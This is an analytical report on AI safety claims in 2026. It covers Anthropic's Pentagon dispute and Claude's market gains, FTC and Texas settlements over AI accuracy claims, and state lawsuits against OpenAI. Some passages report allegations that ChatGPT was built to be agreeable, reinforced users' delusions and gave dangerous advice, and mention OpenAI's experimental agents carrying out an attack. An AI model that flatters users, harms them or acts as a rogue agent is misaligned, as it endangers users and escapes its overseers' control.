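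Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition when he wrote on 20 November, and the petition's status in December is unconfirmed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Until the court acts, the designation under the second law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors.

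### The Pentagon as a customer

The department had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer filed a brief for the government, but many commanders would probably agree. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A hospital might also reject a supplier that required a phone call during an emergency.

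The department only needed to stop using Claude, however, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The ban on contractors went much further, because it stopped other companies from deciding for themselves whether to use Claude.

The replacement deal makes it harder to say what the Pentagon objected to. Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Beats OpenAI’s ChatGPT in App Store Charts* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the agreement included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits on the same two subjects from OpenAI.

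The difference may be who decides what the limits mean. Altman said the department already reflects these principles in law and policy. If the contract only repeats existing rules, it gives OpenAI little control. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he had just lost the business to OpenAI. Comparing OpenAI's final contract with Anthropic's last draft would show whether he was right. Either way, the Pentagon's behaviour is better evidence that a powerful customer dislikes a vendor's veto than that it dislikes safe models.

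### Claude's climb in the app stores

In early February, Claude ranked around number 42 among free iPhone apps in the United States, according to KQ2, a local television station. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that it reached number one on Saturday 28 February, the day after the break. By Monday it was first in Germany too. Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day that week, according to Fortune (2026).

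*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a boycott of ChatGPT at the same time over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *After dispute with Pentagon* (Knop) cites estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that people were removing ChatGPT 295% more often than usual and that Claude's downloads had risen by as much as 51%. Percentages like these can make a small protest look large, because few people delete or review an app on a normal day.

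Claude was already rising before the break. 9to5Mac notes that it first entered the American top ten on 13 February, two weeks earlier, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. New features that alarmed investors in software companies had also drawn attention. Anthropic's growth figures don't isolate the effect of the dispute either, because they cover periods that include the Super Bowl. Tech Digest quotes a spokesperson as saying that free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026.

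Apptopia (2026), another firm that estimates app use, went further and credited Claude's success largely to a better product and paid campaigns to get people to install it. It also estimated that ChatGPT had more American downloads than Claude on 28 February and 1 March, while Claude led Apple's chart. Chart position is therefore weak evidence of how many people switched.

Apptopia's explanation is convincing for the climb into the top ten but less convincing for the last weekend of February. New features in Claude don't explain why people gave ChatGPT one star the day after OpenAI signed a military contract. The dispute probably brought customers to Anthropic, though nobody has a reliable count of them.

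### Whether the gain lasted

Claude kept more of its new users than would be expected if they had joined only in protest. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly briefing, estimated that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March. Its U.S. share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, according to the May edition, and was about 17% in the June edition. Worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and fell to 18 million in May, but Appfigures' *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%* estimates that revenue kept rising, to $92 million in May.

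People who install an app to make a point tend to stop using it. The newcomers kept using and paying for Claude, which suggests that many of them liked it, whatever had made them try it. Publicity about Mythos may also have helped from April onwards.

The boycott of ChatGPT seems to have been much weaker. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell to 38.7% in March, but it had fallen for four months in a row, so the decline began before the dispute. Its downloads rose by 8% that month.

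In its June edition, Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT, because people were increasingly using both. But its published figures are inconsistent. Claude's daily American users had grown about twelvefold since January, while the share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude had grown less than threefold, from 1.4% to 3.7%, and ChatGPT's audience had shrunk. If all the figures covered the same people, the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT would have fallen from 58% to around 11%, but Apptopia reported that it rose. The overlap figures must come from a different group or method, so they can't show how many people switched.

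### What businesses did

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI company. The table draws on three of its monthly reports, *Anthropic's breakout month*, *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The March figures and OpenAI's February figure are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

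| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change, in points | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | −0.9 |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | 34.4% | −1.5 |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.2 | 35.2% | +0.8 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | −2.9 |

Anthropic's large gain in February came almost entirely before the break, which happened on the second-last day of the month, so March is the better test of the dispute's effect. If Anthropic had repeated February's gain in March, its share would have reached 29.3%. Its actual share was 30.6%, which leaves 1.3 points that the dispute might explain. But February's gain was 2.1 points larger than January's, and if March's gain had grown by the same amount again, Anthropic would have reached 31.4% without the dispute. The effect on businesses was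 therefore between small and nonexistent, depending on the assumed trend. OpenAI's share rose slightly in March, so there is no sign that businesses joined the boycott.

Ramp's data cover more than 50,000 businesses (VentureBeat, 2026), but these are all customers of one company, and the count doesn't measure how much each one spends. Ramp doesn't appear to be promoting Anthropic. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian published a list of reasons to remain pessimistic about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

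Companies with government work had much more to lose by staying with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that if the full restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. Anthropic has a reason to estimate these losses on the high side, because it is suing over them.

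These customers were reacting to a government ban. A contractor that dropped Claude to protect its federal contracts might still have thought Claude was the safest model available, so its decision doesn't show how much it valued safety.

### Safety, politics or publicity?

Most people who downloaded Claude that weekend would never have used it to control a weapon, and the refusal did not make the app any less likely to give them bad medical advice or leak their data. If the refusal attracted them, they were rewarding the company's conduct rather than choosing a product because it did well on a safety test. Some shoppers similarly buy from a firm because of how it treats its workers.

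Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, so self-interest can't explain why Germans pushed Claude to number one. They may have admired the principle, disliked Trump or seen Claude in the news.

Politics is a plausible motive in the United States too. Trump had attacked Anthropic by name, and downloading its app was an easy way to disagree with him. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which later supported Anthropic in court, praised the company because it "stood up to the government". People can admire that without having a view on whether Claude is safe.

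If Altman described OpenAI's contract correctly, customers were also choosing between two companies that claimed nearly the same limits. They may have trusted Anthropic's version more because the company had just given up a contract worth up to $200 million. Economists call this a costly signal, an action too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. But few customers may have known what either contract contained.

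Publicity alone can attract users. Grok gained users during the scandal over its sexualised images, even though the publicity about its safety was terrible. Some of Claude's growth in early 2026 could also have come from people hearing its name every day.

Market totals can't separate these motives, because everyone saw the same news in the same week. The August and September rulings, which put Anthropic's refusal back in the news without a Super Bowl campaign, offer a rough check. A jump in downloads on those days would suggest that people were responding to the dispute itself. The comparison would have to cover only a few days, since Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

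### How to measure what safety is worth to buyers

Researchers could answer the question much better with a randomised experiment that shows each participant two chatbots differing at random in price, quality of answers, refusal rate and safety claim. They could also vary whether the seller or an outside laboratory had tested the claim. Because the features vary at random, any consistent preference for chatbots with a safety claim must come from the claim. To study the Pentagon case, the researchers could describe the refusal to one group as a judgment about reliability and to another as defiance of Trump, and tell a third group only that the app was popular.

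The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose a safety claim raises the share of people who choose a product from 50% to 55%. A study comparing two groups would need about 1,560 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with 100 people in each group would usually miss it, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence that the claim doesn't influence buyers.

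Participants should also have something at stake, such as a free month of whichever product they pick, because anyone can tell a researcher that safety matters without giving anything up. For example, most participants in the study cited by Public Knowledge and its allies supported some disclosure of system prompts, but they did not have to pay for it or accept a worse chatbot to get it.

Surveys of corporate buyers have the same problem, and buyers also mean different things by "safety". A bank may rank it above price because it fears leaks of customer data, while a school may do so because it fears harmful answers. A useful survey would ask about these concerns separately, then ask which supplier the company chose and what it gave up to get that supplier. It also matters who paid for a survey, because investors in AI companies run several of them. These investors benefit if a survey suggests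 that their company's selling point wins contracts, whether that is safety for Anthropic or price for a cheaper rival.

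## Four settled cases in which regulators asked for proof

How much safety claims influence buyers is uncertain, but American regulators have already challenged several AI companies over claims about safety, accuracy and bias. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, which began with five cases over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it. The campaign continued after the change of administration in January 2025. Fleischaker reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented their AI's capabilities.

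Four settlements from 2024 and 2025 indicate what evidence regulators expect. The FTC settled with IntelliVision over facial recognition, Evolv over weapons scanners, and Workado over a detector of AI-written text. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over AI summaries of hospital records.

The regulators' accounts of what the four companies did remain allegations, because a settlement is not a finding of fault. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and if the company settles, the FTC does not have to prove it. IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges, and Pieces denied wrongdoing.

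### IntelliVision: "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, which built it into products such as home security systems. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company promised on its website "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". It also promised that an anti-spoofing feature "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". In presentations to trade customers, it claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

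The best evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST several times. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best at matching two pictures of the same person. The "millions of faces" came from about 100,000 people, whose pictures the company had altered to create more. Altering pictures doesn't add new people, though it may help software handle odd angles or poor light.

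The FTC alleged that the claims about accuracy and training were false, and that the claims about bias and spoofing were false or unsupported. IntelliVision had no tests showing that its software was unbiased. It had tested the anti-spoofing feature, but not well enough to support an unqualified promise.

The charge about bias was difficult because people disagree about what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that it might refer to unequal error rates, the developers' intentions or how carefully they trained the system. He declined to choose a definition. IntelliVision had not defined the word either, so he held that the company needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including equal error rates.

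The word "zero" makes the claim even harder to support, because no test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, only that the difference is probably smaller than some amount. Suppose the software wrongly matches strangers once in 10,000 comparisons for one group and three times in 10,000 for another. A test with 1,000 comparisons per group would find no errors in either group about two-thirds of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The company could then truthfully report a perfect score, even though the software makes this error three times as often for one group.

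Under the FTC's order, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing unless it has competent tests to support them when it makes them. It must record its test methods, the number of images, the number of different people in them and anything that contradicts the results. Counting people separately from images would have exposed the problem with the "millions of faces" claim. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* notes that the order became final in mid-January 2025 and lasts 20 years.

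### Evolv: finding every weapon

Evolv's Express scanners screen people at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half of its business.

Evolv's marketing relied partly on a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv called "a trusted, fully independent third party". In a separate statement on this case, Ferguson summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a football stadium in Ohio in which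 the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time.

The FTC alleged that the performance claims were false or unsupported. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of everyone who walked through set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would needlessly stop about 500 of them every morning.

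According to the FTC, Evolv's customers had to choose between high detection and few false alarms. Guardrails have the same trade-off, so a seller that advertises both needs to achieve them at the same setting.

Evolv's interim chief executive said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and that the inquiry concerned past marketing language, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. A scanner that misses some knives can still be worth having, but a buyer has to know roughly how many it misses to decide whether it is worth the price, which EFF puts at about five times that of a traditional metal detector.

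A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have competent evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms, labour costs, test results or its use of AI. Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. Many of the excluded schools had seen the product at work before committing to it or buying more, which may explain the exclusions.

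Customers received no refunds. Ferguson explains that the FTC sued under a provision that, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, allows only orders about future conduct. A company facing this kind of case can therefore keep what it has already earned from the disputed claims, which weakens the deterrent. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought that even the right to cancel exceeded the agency's power.

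Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping the scanners. The schools may have been satisfied with them or had no better option, so their decision doesn't show that they had believed the advertising or that it was true.

### Workado: 98% accuracy on the wrong kind of text

Workado sold its AI Content Detector for $49 a month, mainly to marketers, students and other writers who wanted to know whether a text would look machine-written. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate.

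The FTC complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces this number to an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had trained a detector for academic writing and released it with their test results. Workado put their detector on its website without retraining it or testing it on the kind of text its customers would submit.

| | The students' work | Workado's advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Research abstracts | Blog posts, Wikipedia entries, essays and more |
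| AI systems covered | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard |
| Text behind the 98.3% figure | Academic | Not limited to any kind |

The students had also tested the detector on non-academic text, where its best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado therefore had evidence better suited to its customers' purposes in the same source as the 98.3% figure.

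The FTC alleged that the claim was false or unsupported, and that the detector was little better than a coin toss for marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would be detected. The comparison is fair for those customers, but the FTC went further in its press release and gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. The complaint's figure covers only AI-written text. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% come from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the detector correctly cleared 95.8% of the human text (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

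Like a refusal rate, accuracy depends on the mix of material. If a share q of the text is AI-written, then on these figures:

accuracy = q × 53.2% + (1 − q) × 95.8%

Accuracy would be about 92% for an editor whose contributors rarely use AI (q = 10%), but about 57% for a marketing agency that checks mostly AI-written drafts (q = 90%). Workado should have published both error rates and said what kind of text they applied to.

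The FTC's order, which took effect in August 2025, requires Workado to have competent evidence for any claim about how well its products detect AI content. The company must also keep its test data, a record of how it prevented overlap between training and test material, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. Writing down those reasons would probably have stopped the 98.3% claim, because it is hard to justify testing a tool for marketing copy on research abstracts. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

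### Pieces Technologies: fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries and that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a statement that an AI system has made up) of less than 1 per 100,000.

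The evidence behind the figure was a set of metrics that Pieces had developed itself. How many summaries it checked is unconfirmed.

Texas announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. In its press release, the Texas Attorney General's office said an investigation had "found" that Pieces made deceptive claims about accuracy. In the settlement, the state alleged only that the company may have violated Texas law. Pieces complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The company paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose accurately how reliable its products are and to make sure that hospital staff know how far to trust them.

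Nobody outside the case can tell who was right about the rate, but it's possible to work out how much evidence the claim needed. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.00001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,572

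So Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If it had found any, it would have needed a larger sample.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to support the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |

Pieces had plenty of material in its 5.4 million summaries, but checking enough of them would have been expensive. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A smaller check of 10,000 summaries that found no severe errors would support a claim of a severe error rate below about 1 in 3,300, which is 30 times weaker than the claim Pieces advertised.

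Reviewers also miss some errors. If they notice only 80% of severe ones, the sample has to grow to about 375,000 summaries. These must be randomly selected from summaries produced by the version of the product on sale, because the error rate could be very different at the best-run hospital or in an earlier version.

Even a large sample can't support the claim if the company decides afterwards what counts as "severe". Suppose reviewers find 40 mistakes in 300,000 summaries, and one is a wrong drug dose that a nurse caught in time. If that mistake is severe, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 in 100,000 and the data no longer support the claim, so the company has a reason to call it minor. To prevent this, the company should write the definition before anyone starts checking and have clinicians grade each mistake without knowing how many severe ones have been found so far.

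The unit also needs to be chosen in advance. A rate of 1 per 100,000 could refer to summaries or to individual statements within them. If each summary contains 20 statements, 1 severe error per 100,000 statements is 1 per 5,000 summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would mean 1,080 severe errors instead of 54.

The law doesn't require 95% confidence for every claim. The FTC's orders require evidence that meets the standards of the relevant field, and patient safety specialists might want higher confidence for a tool that could contribute to someone's death. Texas applied its own consumer law. But whichever regulator asks for proof, a company that advertises a number this small needs a sample of roughly this size.

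### What the FTC's orders require

The companies must have their evidence when they make a claim. Workado's order applies this rule when the company first makes the claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter", and requires the evidence to be timely. An AI developer under the same terms could not keep an old test result on its website after changing the model, unless it had good reason to think the result still held.

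The evidence must also match the claim. Workado's tests covered the wrong kind of text, and IntelliVision's spoofing tests were too limited to support its claim. Perplexity made a similar mistake when it tested one version of R1 1776 and served its customers a compressed one.

The companies must also keep the evidence for their claims. The IntelliVision and Workado orders also cover material that contradicts a claim or calls it into question, so a company can't run ten tests and save only the best one. Evolv's order doesn't list test data in the same detail, but it requires the company to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance, which would have to include the evidence for its claims.

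The orders don't require outside testing. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testers, and the agency declined, saying the duty to hold good evidence was enough. A seller may therefore rely on its own tests, as Anthropic does for its behavioural audit of Claude. But if it calls a test independent, the tester must be independent. The seller should avoid what Evolv allegedly did, which was to help design and edit the report.

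Only the companies named in the orders have to follow the detailed record-keeping rules, but any other advertiser without records would struggle to prove it had its evidence in time.

### Claims made to businesses

Most of the buyers in these cases were organisations. IntelliVision sold to manufacturers, Evolv to schools and stadiums, and Pieces to hospitals. Workado's customers included advertisers and marketers. The FTC's complaint against IntelliVision even relied on presentations to trade customers, which the public would never have seen.

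Many of the FTC's more recent AI cases also involved business buyers. Fleischaker reports that in several recent actions the agency revived the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company can be liable for giving others the tools to deceive, such as a sales pitch or prepared answers to customers' questions. A guardrail company that gave its resellers a slide reading "blocks 99% of attacks" could therefore be responsible for the slide even if it never spoke to the final customer.

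Large banks can test products themselves, but a school district can't easily find out how many knives a scanner misses until someone brings one in. The deception test depends on how the targeted group would understand a claim, so an expert audience can change what the claim means. A security engineer may know that a score on a jailbreak benchmark covers only certain attacks, but a head teacher probably doesn't.

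### From scanners to chatbots

None of the four cases concerned a general chatbot's safety training, so they give only indirect guidance on claims such as "our safest model yet". The companies had made specific promises about narrow tools, and someone could check most of them against a correct answer, such as whether a bag contained a knife or whether an AI wrote a paragraph. But people can disagree about whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request, as they did over poems that endorse violence against a ruler.

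The FTC also had outside evidence of a kind it would often lack with chatbots. NIST had already ranked IntelliVision's software against competitors' products, and the Norwegian students had published the results that undercut Workado's claim. Jailbreak tests have no common standard, so an order that requires evidence based on "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields" would be harder to apply to them.

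Because the cases settled, no judge had to decide whether the FTC's legal theories were right. A large developer could afford to fight such a case and argue that its statements about safety are opinion or puffery. Courts may consider these arguments in the pending lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements.

IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim is the closest match to a claim about jailbreaks, because both concern people deliberately trying to fool the system. The FTC objected that the company had promised its software could not be fooled by a photograph after testing too limited to support that promise. It did not allege that anyone had actually fooled the software this way. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its model "cannot be jailbroken" could face a similar complaint before anyone jailbreaks it.

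## The lawsuits over OpenAI's statements about safety

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, asking courts to decide whether a developer's statements about a general chatbot's safety can be deceptive. None of the four settlements tested that question. The states object to OpenAI's statements to consumers that ChatGPT was safe, especially for teenagers, and to its statements to the public that it contained and monitored its experimental models during testing. Consumer law applies fairly well to the statements to consumers, but it is harder to apply to the statements about testing because few people choose a chatbot for the way its developer runs experiments. The states' accounts of what OpenAI did are allegations.

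### Who sued, and when

Florida sued first, filing a case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Two of them, deceptive practices under the state's consumer law and fraudulent misrepresentation, depend mainly on what OpenAI said. Most of the others, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, concern the product, so Florida could win without a ruling on OpenAI's advertising. A separate criminal investigation was already under way, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Prosecutors opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

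Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and news outlets reported in October that it had issued subpoenas. The agency has not confirmed which statements it is examining. In July it had proposed treating undisclosed steering as deception, so its questions may differ from the states'. An investigation is a much weaker step than a lawsuit, because the FTC does not accuse a company of anything until it files a complaint.

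On 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models.

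The states had experience with this kind of case. Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Some of the lawyers may have a financial interest too. In an April letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), Iowa's attorney general asked permission to hire an outside firm for a possible case against OpenAI. The office recommended a contingent fee, which normally means that the firm earns a share of whatever the state recovers. Such lawyers, like the security companies that publish jailbreaks, can profit from a fault they have correctly identified.

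California sued on 16 November, mainly over an attack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July. Campbell (2026) reports in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* that some of the October suits cover both ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's trouble with rogue agents.

### What OpenAI told consumers

Florida quotes a wide range of OpenAI's marketing. The table sets some of it beside the conduct that Florida says contradicts it.

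| What OpenAI told consumers | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version doesn't check ages, and parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months so that it could launch a day before a Google model |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT invents court cases and gives wrong tax advice |
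| Posts that promote ChatGPT for managing health care | ChatGPT told a teenager that it was safe to combine two drugs, and he died after taking them |
| Advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a farm and a family food business | The advertisements don't mention that it can be wrong |

According to *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), the eight states similarly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that, in its petition, Iowa also accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings or restrict what minors can do.

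The statement about teenagers is the riskiest one in the table for OpenAI. "By default" has a fairly clear meaning, that a teenager gets the protection without anyone switching it on. "Helps" softens the promise, but a parent would still expect the default settings to make a real difference. A protection that starts only after a parent links two accounts isn't a default. OpenAI says ChatGPT also has protections in the model itself, which could work without a parent's help, but only if OpenAI knows or guesses that the user is a teenager.

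The evidence for the claim therefore needs two parts. Let d be the share of teenage use that OpenAI recognises as teenage, and p the share of dangerous answers that its protections prevent once it has recognised the user. If recognised and unrecognised teenagers would otherwise get dangerous answers equally often, then:

share of dangerous answers prevented = d × p

If OpenAI recognised 60% of teenage use and its protections stopped 90% of dangerous answers in that use, it would prevent 54% of dangerous answers to teenagers. A test on accounts already labelled as teenagers' would show only the 90% figure. The true share prevented could be lower than 54%, since teenagers who lie about their age may also ask riskier questions.

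Florida's most serious examples may involve an older version of ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, died in 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. Florida doesn't give a date for the post that made the "by default" claim. If OpenAI published it after adding the controls, the earlier deaths are weak evidence that the claim was false. Florida needs to show what teenagers could get from ChatGPT on its default settings when OpenAI made the claim.

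Some of the research it cites comes closer. Staff of the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning, then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. This directly tested the right product with the right kind of user, though it also predates the parental controls. Other figures are less useful. In one study, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month, but Florida gives that figure for a group of chatbots that included ChatGPT, so the rate for ChatGPT alone could be much higher or lower.

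### Slogans and facts

"Core to our mission" is probably puffery. It describes a company's values, and OpenAI could put speed first in one launch and still care about safety. OpenAI's safety framework is a better source of specific promises. Florida says the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors, and that employees were dismayed when the company treated the framework as an afterthought in launching GPT-4o. If OpenAI told customers that it followed the framework, a court could compare that statement with records of what staff did. Florida would also have to show that GPT-4o counted as high-risk under the framework's rules.

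The line about "Ph.D. level experts" falls somewhere in between. Few buyers would take it literally, but many would expect expert knowledge, though they might not expect the chatbot to be free of mistakes. Florida has plenty of evidence that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but some of it is older than GPT-5, the model Altman was describing. A Florida appeals judge warned about invented court cases as early as 2024.

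Florida also quotes one much more specific claim. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. This claim can be tested, but Florida offers no data science test to contradict it. Florida relies instead on errors in news, law, tax and medicine, which could show that ChatGPT is often unreliable but are not evidence against this claim.

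For health advice, Florida has a more suitable study, in which ordinary people who used AI systems, including ChatGPT, to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people who relied on their own judgment. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study tested the use that OpenAI's posts encouraged, among the kind of people who would see them. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people worse at diagnosis, so it is stronger evidence against an advertisement promising better health decisions than against one promising help preparing for a doctor's appointment.

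Florida's most unusual theory is that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language are false claims to be human. The word "I" is unlikely to mislead an adult who has chosen to use an AI chatbot. Florida's argument is stronger for children, who may not fully understand the difference between a person and a program that imitates one. If OpenAI targets teenagers, the question is how an ordinary teenager would understand ChatGPT. Florida would still need evidence that teenagers are misled, which a survey could provide.

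### Would the claims affect a purchase?

Florida alleges that safety matters to people's decisions to use or pay for ChatGPT. The FTC generally presumes that safety claims are material, and under Florida's consumer law, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. The state therefore doesn't need an experiment measuring how much buyers value safety. It is also common sense that a promise about teenage safety could matter to a parent deciding whether to let a 14-year-old use a chatbot.

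The fraud claim requires more than the claim under Florida's consumer law, for which the state has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable person. For fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and that people in Florida relied on the company's assurances when they signed up. Reliance will be hard to prove, since many teenagers probably started using ChatGPT because their friends did, without seeing any of the posts that Florida quotes.

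Much of the complaint also concerns Altman's character. Florida repeats accusations by former colleagues and board members that he misled them, including about safety reviews. If true, these accusations would help show what OpenAI's leaders knew, but not that a particular advertisement was false, because a dishonest executive can still run a true advertisement.

### Warnings that few customers read

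OpenAI has published many warnings about its models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida uses this sentence to argue that OpenAI has known about the danger for years. The report also described a method for reducing such answers, so the sentence is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem in 2023 but weak evidence of how common it was in later products.

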